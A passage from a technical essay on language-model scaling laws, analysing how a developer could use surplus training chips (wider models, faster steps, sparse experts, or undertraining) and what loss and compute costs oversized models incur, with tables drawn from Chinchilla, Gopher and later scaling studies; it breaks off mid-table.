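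Epoch AI acknowledges that undertraining would get a run past the latency limit but does not consider it plausible, because undertraining turns compute into capability less efficiently. That is a good reason not to buy chips for an undertrained run, but a weaker reason for a developer to avoid one when its existing chips would otherwise sit idle.

### Width in place of depth

Whether depth can stay fixed depends on how well extra width makes up for missing layers. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on this question and took their depth rule from the model sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues happened to choose. Later studies have tested this question more directly but disagree.

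In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. The models had 3 to 80 layers, with wide and narrow versions at similar sizes. For a given number of operations, the deeper models had lower loss. Among three models of about 1 billion parameters, with 8, 18 and 36 layers, accuracy on standard tests rose with depth at roughly equal compute.

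When McLeish and colleagues counted chip-hours instead of operations, the ranking changed, and wider models reached a given loss sooner because the chips processed them faster. They think this probably reflects their setup, which split models by width and never by depth. A cluster with good pipeline parallelism might run the deep models faster. Their result still fits the theory, in which wide layers are easier to split across chips.

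In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) estimated separate loss penalties for limited width and limited depth from about 200 of the Chinchilla data points. The width penalty falls as width^−0.98 in their fit, and the depth penalty as depth^−1.2. They think the depth penalty falls this way because most layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging. Because the penalties are separate, adding width cannot remove the loss caused by too few layers.

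The parameter count N grows roughly as width squared times depth. For a given N, the depth that minimises the sum of the fitted width and depth penalties grows as N^0.29, close to the Chinchilla rule. At that depth, the depth penalty makes up 29 per cent of the total penalty for limited size, so widening the model without adding layers can remove at most the other 71 per cent.

| Increase in parameters | Penalty removed by width alone | Penalty removed by width and depth together |
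|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20% | 21% |
| 4 times | 35% | 38% |
| 10 times | 48% | 55% |

A developer who doubles or quadruples the model can therefore put all the new parameters into width with little effect on loss. For the reference model, the whole size penalty is about 0.02 in loss, and keeping the depth fixed while quadrupling the parameters would add less than 0.001. Width becomes a poor substitute for depth only at much larger increases in model size.

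These estimates are uncertain. McLeish and colleagues point out that width and depth mostly vary together in the models behind earlier scaling laws, which makes their effects hard to separate. Liu and colleagues put the depth exponent anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5.

Fahim and Karim (2026) go further in *The Depth Delusion*, arguing that many models are too deep. From 30 models with 17 million to 7 billion parameters, they estimate that the best width grows as C^0.34 and the best depth only as C^0.12. Their 64-layer model with 6.4 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model with 6.9 billion. That gap is suspiciously large, because the entire penalty for limited parameters at that size is about 0.18 in the loss fit of Besiroglu and colleagues. The deep model may simply have trained badly. The result also conflicts with the advantage that McLeish and colleagues found for depth.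 Still, none of this evidence rules out a moderate increase in width alone for a developer with surplus chips.

### Faster steps instead of a larger model

Splitting the same model across more chips can also shorten each step. More steps then fit before the deadline, so the run can process more tokens without a larger batch. The reference run's 10-second step is far above the latency minimum of about 8 milliseconds for 211 layers.

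*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) projects how many H100 chips a dense model of 70 billion parameters can use in practice when the batch is fixed at 1,024 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens. The projection starts with 1,024 copies of the model, each processing one sequence, and then gives each copy more chips.

| Chips | Width split | Pipeline stages | Step time | Work per chip |
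|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 1 | 2.10 s | 100% |
| 8,192 | 8 | 1 | 1.08 s | 97% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 2 | 0.69 s | 76% |
| 32,768 | 8 | 4 | 0.56 s | 47% |
| 65,536 | 8 | 8 | 0.59 s | 22% |

Using eight times as many chips makes each step 3.75 times faster, but adding more chips beyond that makes the steps slower. Min confines each width split to the eight chips of one server. Once the split reaches eight, a copy of the model can use more chips only by adding pipeline stages. These don't speed up the arithmetic for a single sequence, which has to pass through the stages in order. Adding stages helps at first because each chip holds fewer parameters and has fewer gradients to exchange. By the fourth stage, the arithmetic for one sequence takes about 0.34 seconds of the 0.56-second step, and further stages cannot shorten it.

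These times are simulated, and calibrated partly on Nvidia's published measurements. The cap of eight also matters a great deal, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that servers with much faster links between them could split the width about 20 times further. Their formula gives roughly 19,000 usable chips for Min's model and batch, and in Min's projection the work per chip falls below 80 per cent at around 15,000 chips. The two analyses make different assumptions about hardware and layout, so their close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the formula is about right at this scale.

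Min's projections for other sizes show how a larger model absorbs more chips when the batch stays the same.

| Parameters | Most efficient layout | Fastest layout |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 chips, 0.60 s per step | 1,024 chips, 0.22 s per step |
| 8 billion | 512 chips, 1.00 s per step | 2,048 chips, 0.60 s per step |
| 32 billion | 2,048 chips, 1.95 s per step | 8,192 chips, 0.70 s per step |
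| 70 billion | 4,096 chips, 2.10 s per step | 32,768 chips, 0.56 s per step |

The largest model has 47 times as many parameters as the smallest and can use 32 times as many chips, whether the aim is efficiency or speed. At this batch size, someone with 30,000 chips could use all of them to train the 70-billion-parameter model, but fewer than half to train the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

This weakens the assumption that the reference run has a fixed number of steps. For the 71 trillion tokens that suit twice the compute, the D^0.47 law allows a batch of about 74 million tokens, so the run needs about 960,000 steps of a little over 8 seconds each. Two clusters would occupy about 640,000 chips, well below the theoretical limit of 4.8 million for the original model. If real clusters could get close to that limit, the developer could use the second cluster without undertraining. A larger model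 is the better use of the second cluster only when the network, the software or the number of chips keeps steps from getting faster.

Real clusters are harder to run than the theory assumes. Coles and colleagues report that early production runs of Apertus varied widely in speed because of interacting problems with chip drivers, the operating system, the network and shared storage. Those runs had only about 4,000 chips, while Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits concern clusters of millions.

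### Sparse models

The estimates so far assume a dense model, but many large models are sparse. In the usual sparse design, called a mixture of experts, each layer contains many separate blocks of parameters, the experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Training compute is about 6 times the number of active parameters, which are those a given token uses, times the number of tokens. The memory the model needs depends instead on its total number of parameters.

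Adding experts does little to occupy idle chips. If a developer replaces a block with eight experts of the same size and sends each token to one of them, the block has eight times as many parameters, but each token needs the same amount of arithmetic. For a sparse model, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula divides the total parameters by the sparsity factor, so the number of usable chips depends only on the active parameters.

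More experts can still improve the model. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that, for the same training compute, larger and sparser models reach a lower loss if memory use and communication time are ignored. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found the same in models with up to 79 billion total parameters, where the sparsest design considered always had the lowest predicted loss. When the paper included the actual speed of a cluster of four servers running for five days, the best design was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest design's. Chips training very sparse models spend more time moving data and less time calculating. A second cluster could therefore supply memory for more experts, but much of its arithmetic capacity would go unused.

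Sparsity also leaves more room for a larger batch, because each expert processes only some of the tokens and its gradients are therefore noisier. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a model that sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so that each expert processes about 3 per cent of the batch. With the reference batch of 63 million tokens, that would be about 2 million tokens per expert. The parts of the model that every token uses, such as attention, still process the whole batch, so a batch that is too large affects them first.

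*Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) explains the resulting trade-off with a simple three-term model of the loss. One term grows as the run takes fewer steps, and the other two reflect gradient noise in the shared parameters and in the experts. The best batch size rises as the share of active experts falls. However, it less than doubles when the share halves, so each expert gets fewer tokens per batch.

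Whether larger batches make larger sparse runs possible depends on how many tokens a sparse model needs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens for every parameter, active or not. Under that assumption, a model with eight times the sparsity needs a batch 2.8 times as large to keep the same efficient limit. If the number of tokens depends on active parameters instead, the sparsity factor cancels out and any increase in batch size raises the limit. They list the choice between total and active parameters as an open question. In their simulations, which let the batch grow as the square root of sparsity, the efficient limit on H100 chips is 7 × 10^28 FLOP for sparse models and 2 × 10^28 for dense ones.

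The developer of a sparse model has to increase the number of active parameters to give a second cluster more arithmetic to do. Widening the experts does this, just as widening the layers does in a dense model. Sending each token to more experts also works, but the chips then have to combine those experts' outputs in every layer, which adds to the communication that limits large clusters.

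## How much loss is given up by trading tokens for parameters

Widening the model lets a developer put a second cluster to use, but leaves fewer tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal split. The loss law can be used to estimate the effect of this trade. A developer racing towards a known target needs to know how many tokens a larger model saves, and how much extra compute it uses, in reaching the same loss. One who wants the best model from a fixed budget needs to know how much capability is lost at equal compute.

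### Equal loss: fewer tokens, more compute

At the compute-optimal point, αA/N^α = βG/D^β. The parameter penalty therefore makes up β/(α + β) of the reducible loss, and the token penalty makes up the rest. With the exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues, the shares are 51.3 and 48.7 per cent. Now multiply the parameters by k and the tokens by d. The loss stays the same if

0.513 × k^−0.3478 + 0.487 × d^−0.3658 = 1

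Under this law, the result doesn't depend on the compute budget or the constants E, A and G, so it is the same for a run of any size.

Doubling the model from its optimal size multiplies its parameter penalty by 2^−0.3478 = 0.786, which lowers it from 0.513 to 0.403 of the original reducible loss. The token penalty can then rise from 0.487 to 0.597, or by 22.5 per cent, without raising the loss. Because this penalty changes slowly with the number of tokens, that rise allows a 43 per cent cut in tokens, to d = 1.225^(−1/0.3658) = 0.57 times the original number. Training twice the parameters on 0.57 times the tokens takes 1.15 times the compute.

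| Model size (optimal = 1) | Tokens | Compute | Tokens saved by another 1% of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 0.64% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.59 | 0.44% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 2.87 | 0.28% |
| Unlimited | 0.14 | unlimited | none |

The last column shows the percentage of tokens that a 1 per cent increase in parameters replaces. At the optimum this is 1 per cent, so a slightly larger model needs almost no extra compute. At four times the optimal size, it is less than half a per cent.

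Even an infinitely large model needs 14 per cent of the tokens, because removing the whole parameter penalty lets the token penalty grow by only a limited amount. The blog Educating Silicon gives the same figures for models 2, 4 and 10 times the optimal size but puts the limit at about 16 per cent, which is the value for a model 1,000 times the optimal size.

The law has no term for batch size, so these savings assume a well-chosen batch.

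### Equal compute: a less capable model

With compute fixed, a model k times the optimal size gets only 1/k of the optimal number of tokens. Its reducible loss, relative to the optimal run's, is

0.513 × k^−0.3478 + 0.487 × k^0.3658

For a model twice the optimal size, this comes to 0.403 + 0.628 = 1.031, an increase of 3.1 per cent in reducible loss. Along the compute-optimal path, reducible loss falls as C^−0.178, so a compute-optimal run would reach the same loss with 84 per cent of the compute, which is the oversized run's effective compute.

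*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure and calls the wasted compute "deadweight compute loss", by analogy with the value an economy loses when prices are distorted.

The next table applies this to the reference run, which has about 15 tokens per parameter at its optimum. The table's figures are calculated from the fitted law.

| Model size (optimal = 1) | Tokens per parameter | Added loss | Effective compute |
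|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 0.0004 | 94% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 0.0013 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 18% |

The added losses look tiny because the reference run is already close to the law's minimum. Its predicted loss is about 1.859, of which 1.817 is irreducible. Halving the compute of a well-balanced run at this scale would raise the loss by only 0.0055, so an increase of 0.005 is equivalent to losing almost half the cluster. Czech and colleagues note that at large enough budgets the irreducible part dominates and every split of compute becomes about equally good. <br>

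The two tables diverge for very large models because "10 times too large" means different things in them. The first table compares a model's size with that of the best model for the loss reached, and the second with that of the best model for the compute spent. A model 10 times too large for its compute budget reaches the same loss as the best model for 18 per cent of that budget. The best model for the smaller budget is itself smaller, so the oversized model is 24 times too large by the first table's measure.

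### Why small departures cost little

Because the two penalties balance at the optimum, the curve of loss against model size is flat there, and the cost of moving away grows with the square of the distance, measured in doublings. Expanding the loss law around the optimum gives a useful shortcut:

effective compute share ≈ exp(−½(α + β)(ln k)²)

A model four times too large is two doublings from the optimum instead of one, so the exponent is four times as big. Raising 0.84 to the fourth power gives 0.50, close to the exact 51 per cent. The approximation is less accurate further from the optimum, giving 15 per cent instead of 18 for a model 10 times too large.

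The shortcut also applies to models that are too small. A common way to find the best model size is to train several sizes with the same compute and fit a parabola to their losses. Czech and colleagues show that on published data from Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, this method gave a token count about 60 per cent higher than a direct fit of the loss law did, and so a smaller model. They calculate that this error would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute at the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The shortcut, with the exponents used above, gives between 7 and 8 per cent.

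This flatness helps a developer who has a second cluster. If the developer doubles the size of the reference model and still trains it on 50 trillion tokens, the model is only 1.4 times the compute-optimal size for the doubled budget, which wastes about 4 per cent of the compute.

### The early estimate, and how the optimum moved

Kaplan and colleagues described this flat region in 2020. They calculated that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size could reach the same loss with at most about 20 per cent more compute. For the number of steps, relative to the optimal model's, they derived

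[1 + (α_S/α_N)(1 − k^−α_N)]^(−1/α_S)

Here α_N = 0.077 describes how loss falls with model size, and α_S = 0.76 describes how it falls with steps. At 2.2 times the optimal size, this gives the 45 per cent reduction in steps mentioned earlier. They warned against trusting the equation for very large models, because it describes learning only after an initial phase, which may take up much of a very large model's run on a limited budget.

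The later loss law predicts almost the same extra compute as the 2020 formula. With the exponents of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model can be 0.53 to 2.25 times the optimal size for 20 per cent extra compute. For models 4 and 10 times the optimal size, the 2020 formula gives 1.61 and 2.84 times the compute, compared with 1.59 and 2.87 in the table above.

The optimum from which the range is measured has changed. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, so ten times the compute meant a model more than five times as large, trained on fewer than twice as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. At 10^21 FLOP, the two rules give fairly similar model sizes, 4.7 billion and 2.9 billion parameters, but the gap widens with compute.

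At the reference budget of 10^27 FLOP, the 2020 rule gives roughly a trillion tokens and about 190 trillion parameters, 56 times as many as the reference model has. A developer following that rule would have considered any size from about 110 trillion to 410 trillion parameters close to optimal, but the equivalent range under the corrected law is about 1.8 trillion to 7.4 trillion.

### Why published optima disagree

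In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) traced most of this gap to how the 2020 experiments were run. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, starting with a setup close to the original and changing it in stages. At each stage they fitted how the best model size grows with compute and extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget, for which Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen 70 billion parameters.

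| Setup | Growth of best size | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | C^0.84 | 3 trillion |
| Counting the last layer's arithmetic | C^0.71 | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup | C^0.60 | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | C^0.57 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | C^0.50 | 77 billion |

The 2020 work left out the compute used by the last layer, which predicts the next token. This understated total compute by roughly 10 per cent for the larger models but 90 per cent for the smallest, which distorted the trend.

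Warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size. That was longer than some of the smallest runs should have lasted in total. Small models needed extra tokens to get past it, which made the best number of tokens appear to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

The final change is the most relevant here because it involves batch size. Every original run used about 524,000 tokens per batch, so the smallest compute-optimal models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues instead chose the batch size, learning rate and one of AdamW's averaging settings separately for each model size. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the batch size problem and corrected for it afterwards by calculation, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

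Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the disagreement on learning-rate decay, the gradual lowering of the learning rate during a run. But matching the decay to each run's length lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the last row of the table matches Chinchilla without any decay. The best model size therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and a badly tuned recipe can make an oversized model look optimal.

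The best model size also depends on the training text. Czech and colleagues list three DeepSeek estimates, each for a different dataset, in which it grows with compute C as C^0.45, C^0.52 and C^0.58. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek found that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for better text. A developer with unusually good text may therefore be able to enlarge the model further before it counts as undertrained.

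### How far the cost depends on the fit

The extra loss from an oversized model also depends on the fitted exponents. The table below shows the results of the equal-compute formula for five fits. Schaipp produced the last two from the same set of training runs, one by fitting the usual loss law and the other by simplifying the law that has separate terms for batch size and steps.

| Fit | E | α | β | Growth of best size | Effective compute at 2, 4 and 10 times the best size |
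|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | C^0.46 | 86%, 57%, 23% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | C^0.51 | 84%, 51%, 18% |
| The same, with five outliers restored | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | C^0.57 | 82%, 47%, 13% |
| Schaipp, usual loss law | 1.26 | 0.166 | 0.336 | C^0.67 | 88%, 60%, 24% |
| Schaipp, simplified three-term law | 0.00 | 0.132 | 0.079 | C^0.37 | 95%, 82%, 59% |

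In the first four rows, doubling the model wastes between 12 and 18 per cent of the compute. The penalty is much smaller in the last row, but that row relies on the impossible irreducible loss of zero noted earlier. A fit with a lower irreducible loss, E, must match the same measurements with a slower decline, so it has smaller exponents and predicts a smaller penalty for departing from the optimum. In all five fits, α + β rises with E.

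Estimates of how fast the best model size grows with compute vary far more. Schaipp's two fits use the same runs, but the best size grows as C^0.67 in one and C^0.37 in the other. Over a millionfold increase in compute, that difference alone changes the recommended size by a factor of about 60.

The coefficients printed for Schaipp's usual loss law cannot be used to locate the optimum. They give a loss of about 4.3 for a model with 268 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, while the three-term law gives about 2.5. This is probably because Schaipp reports averages over five fits. The coefficients depend on one another, so the averaged set may not match any of the five fits.

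Even when the same formula is fitted to the same dataset, the predictions can vary widely. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative coefficients that matched the data at least as well as those found by the standard fitting method. They used four published datasets, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each. The alternatives' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard method's fitting error was between 2 and 180 per cent above the lowest possible. But in a synthetic example, the estimates from two fits within 1 per cent of the lowest error still differed by a factor of about 75.

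Comparing two runs with the same compute is safer than forecasting a loss, because E cancels out, but the position of the optimum is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with an optimum anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. At the reference budget, this puts the best model anywhere between 2.0 trillion and 6.5 trillion parameters. A model of 6.6 trillion parameters trained with that budget could be almost exactly optimal, or more than three times too large, with an effective compute of about 62 per cent.

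The law is least reliable for severely undertrained models. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded from their main fit had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of them had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models with similar compute, and the reason is unclear. Including them raises β from 0.366 to 0.452 and more than doubles its standard error. At the reference budget, a model 10 times the optimal size would have 0.15 tokens per parameter. This is well within the range where the formula failed, so the model's effective compute could be far below 18 per cent. A model twice the optimal size would have 3.8 tokens per parameter, well outside that range.

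## What experiments with oversized models found

Under the loss law, a model four times larger than optimal for its compute budget performs only as well as an optimally sized model trained with about half the compute. Comparing two large DeepMind models provides a check on this figure. Other experiments resemble a batch-limited run less closely, because they repeat a small dataset many times or add parameters that most tokens never use.

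### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the optimal model for the same compute would be about a quarter of that size, and trained Chinchilla to test the prediction.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
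| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Batch size (tokens) | 3 million, then 6 million | 1.5 million, then 3 million |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also predicted text better in all 19 parts of The Pile, a public collection of text. Its error, measured in bits per byte, was 2.7 to 16.5 per cent lower, with a median reduction of 4.2 per cent.

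That gap is larger than the loss law predicts. With the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, the law gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of 1.3 per cent. With the original coefficients, the difference is 2.8 per cent.

The models also differed in ways other than size, and most of these differences favoured Chinchilla. Its developers replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes clearly lowered the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test text, so they put more weight on benchmarks such as MMLU.

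Batch size may have contributed too. Gopher's batches were twice as large as Chinchilla's, and it took only about 70,000 steps, compared with more than 600,000 for Chinchilla. By Bergsma's law, their batch sizes would have wasted about 19 per cent of Gopher's tokens but only 5 per cent of Chinchilla's. Allowing for this raises the predicted gap from 1.3 to about 1.7 per cent, still well below the measured gap. The law may also underestimate the waste for a model with so few tokens per parameter.

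Hoffmann and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison at 10^21 FLOP. They trained models of 2.8 billion and 4.7 billion parameters with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model, trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, finished with a lower loss than the larger one, trained on about 7. The loss law predicts a gap of only 0.009. Doubling the size of a compute-optimal model is much closer to this case than to Gopher's.

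Both comparisons hold compute fixed, so they show that training an oversized model is a poor way to use a given amount of compute, but they don't test whether training a larger model is better than leaving a second cluster idle.

### More parameters on the same text

In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues ran a closer test of that choice by training models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text. At 20 tokens per parameter, that much text would suit a model of only 10 million parameters, so their largest model was 140 times the usual size.

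Each model could go through the text several times. With standard settings, increasing model size soon stopped helping. Going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The likely cause is overfitting. When passages repeat, a model with several parameters per token can reduce its training loss by memorising them, which doesn't help it predict new text.

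The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which makes memorising harder. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. Once Kim and colleagues had tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes for each size, the loss fell steadily as the model grew. With N in billions of parameters, their fit is

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Each doubling of the model therefore removes about half of the remaining gap to a loss of 3.43. In the ordinary loss law, a doubling removes only 21 per cent of the parameter penalty. But even an infinitely large model could not get below 3.43 on this text.

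Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models from different random starting points and combined their predictions. An ensemble of three did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

| Recipe | Loss | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best model | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| One model with tuned weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.3 times as much |
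| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | not given |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.2 times as much |

The last three rows are extrapolations from a handful of points. Among the models that Kim and colleagues actually trained, the best single model's result was equivalent to having 2.1 times as much text, and the best ensemble's, with five models, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain.

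### What carries over to a batch-limited run

A developer limited by batch size may have enough text to train on each token only once. Memorising a passage then doesn't help, because the model never sees it again. Hoffmann and colleagues note that in this case the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. The overfitting that Kim and colleagues found is therefore not a reason to expect a larger model to fail in a single pass, and their weight decay settings are not a guide for such a run. The steep gain from each doubling may not carry over either.

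The ceiling broadly carries over, because under the ordinary loss law even an infinitely large model needs about 14 per cent of the compute-optimal number of tokens to reach the same loss.

The ensemble result suggests that a second cluster could instead train another model of the original size independently on the same tokens. Neither model would need a larger batch, and the clusters would not have to exchange gradients. This would have been the better choice in Kim and colleagues' setting. Based on their fitted curves, adding a second 300-million-parameter model lowers the loss from 3.57 to roughly 3.46, while doubling the size of the first lowers it to roughly 3.51. Their experiments don't show whether ensembles gain as much when each model sees each token only once.

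Min later found that results on repeated text depend heavily on batch size, which Kim and colleagues had held fixed. Min trained models of three sizes on a pool of 1 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size.

| Parameters | Loss at 0.26 million tokens per batch | Loss at 2.1 million tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.332 | 3.416 |
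| 474 million | 3.093 | 3.136 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.977 | 3.124 |

Going from 474 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.116 at the smaller batch size, but by only 0.012 at the larger one. A developer who had already enlarged the batch would have gained almost nothing from tripling the model's size.

Min's explanation is that the noisy gradients of small batches discourage memorising, so this interaction should be weaker on fresh text. The interaction matters for a developer who runs out of text and has to repeat it, because the best batch size then falls, while using surplus chips requires a larger one. In one comparison with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a large batch on 64 chips gave the lowest loss when there was time for about 8,000 steps, but a small batch on 16 chips did better when there was time for 32,000.

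Some of the loss that Min recovered was unrelated to model size. Kim and colleagues trained on the same sequences in the same order on every pass. Reshuffling the sequences lowered the loss of Min's largest model from 3.205 to 3.124 at the larger batch size, and cutting the documents into new sequences on each pass lowered it to 3.064. These gains are larger than the gain from tripling the model's size.

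### A fixed time on one chip

In *Time is Not Compute*, Liu (2026) trained models of 50 million to about 1 billion parameters on single consumer graphics cards, for between five minutes and 24 hours, to find the best model size for a given training time. The best size grew as time^0.60, faster than the compute^0.50 in Chinchilla. This is limited evidence for using larger models under a deadline, because the experiment had only 48 million tokens of text. In 12 hours, the smallest model went through all of it more than 250 times and overfitted, which pushed the best size upwards.

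Liu also argues that larger models use a graphics card more efficiently, with speed in tokens per second falling only as N^−0.8. The speeds listed in the paper don't support this. The model with 519 million parameters is about 10 times the size of the smallest and runs 12 times slower, so repetition remains the main explanation. The exponent was also unstable, moving between 0.44 and 0.75 as Liu added longer runs, and Liu expects that more text could bring it closer to 0.50. Each run used one chip and a small batch, so none came near the limits that affect a large cluster.

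### Whether equal loss means equal capability

All the estimates of what an oversized model costs are in terms of loss, but developers care about what a model can do. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested how well one predicts the other. They trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared their loss with their average error on 17 tasks. The relationship fitted a simple curve:

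error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a very poor model, and k and γ are fitted constants. Using smaller models, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05 per cent of its value, and that of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 640 tokens per parameter to within 3.6 per cent. Models trained on the same text therefore seem to have similar average ability at similar loss, even when their ratios of tokens to parameters differ widely.

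The prediction was much worse for individual tasks. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the predicted error on HellaSwag was off by 26 to 82 per cent, depending on the training text. Gadre and colleagues also fitted their trend only to models with 20 or more tokens per parameter. At 5, losses no longer followed the trend, though they had tuned their training settings only at 20. Doubling the size of the reference model on the same text leaves it with fewer than 8 tokens per parameter, which is between the ratio of 10 that still gave nearly compute-optimal results and the lower ratio that did not.

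#### Facts and reasoning

The best model size for a given compute budget depends on the skill being measured. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget, they found which size gave the lowest loss on the answers to factual questions and which gave the lowest loss on code. The best size was larger for factual questions, while code benefited more from extra tokens. The difference remained when they compared the two at equal shares of relevant training text, although they tested this only at the smallest budget. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, so a model needs more parameters to store them.

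These differences are small compared with doubling the model's size. The choice of test text changed the best size by a little over 30 per cent at the smallest budget and by more than 10 per cent at the three largest. Under the loss law, getting the size wrong by 30 per cent wastes only 2 to 3 per cent of the compute. Favouring parameters over training text also has limits. Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but recalled fewer facts, because it was trained on so little text.

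Results from sparse models give a stronger reason for caution. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many sparse models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the width, the number of experts and how many experts each token used. Adding experts lowered the loss on new text throughout, and it improved factual recall. But accuracy on school mathematics problems rose only until the models reached about 20 tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this dataset, and then declined.

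Past the peak, models with lower loss did worse at mathematics. Nakamura and colleagues tried to fix this with reinforcement learning on math problems and, separately, by taking the most common answer from 128 attempts. Both methods raised accuracy, but it still declined past the peak. Models trained mainly on code showed a similar pattern on programming tests.

It is unclear how far this finding applies to a wider dense model. Nakamura and colleagues also found that, at the same loss, models that used more experts per token reasoned better. Widening a dense model increases the arithmetic per token, which should help reasoning if the same pattern holds, but it also lowers the number of tokens per parameter, which may hurt. Almost all of their runs used close to the optimal number of tokens, or more, for the parameters active on each token, so they tested few, if any, models that were undertrained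 in that sense. The finding applies more directly to a developer who uses a second cluster's memory to add experts, since the resulting model could reason less well than its lower loss suggests.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports contrary evidence from models trained on records of human games and tested on puzzles. At a given compute budget, the split between parameters and tokens that gave the lowest loss was also close to the best for solving puzzles, whether a model had one attempt or 16. The budgets stopped at 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, and training on a single kind of game cannot show the difference between facts and reasoning that appears with general text.

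#### After fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model further on specific tasks before releasing it, and a model with lower loss before this training is not always better after it. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models trained with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned on reasoning tasks. Models with lower loss before fine-tuning usually did better afterwards, but in three of the five groups of models, some did worse than models with higher loss.

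That experiment varied weight decay, not model size, so it doesn't show whether undertrained models respond better or worse to fine-tuning. Gadre and colleagues say the related question about overtrained models is open. Doubling the size of the reference model at equal compute is predicted to raise loss by only 0.0013, and a difference that small could easily matter less than the choice of weight decay.

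### Tokens per parameter in actual models

Undertrained models were once normal. The largest dense models of 2020 to 2022, as listed by Hoffmann and colleagues, were all trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues give the ratios for the later Llama models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
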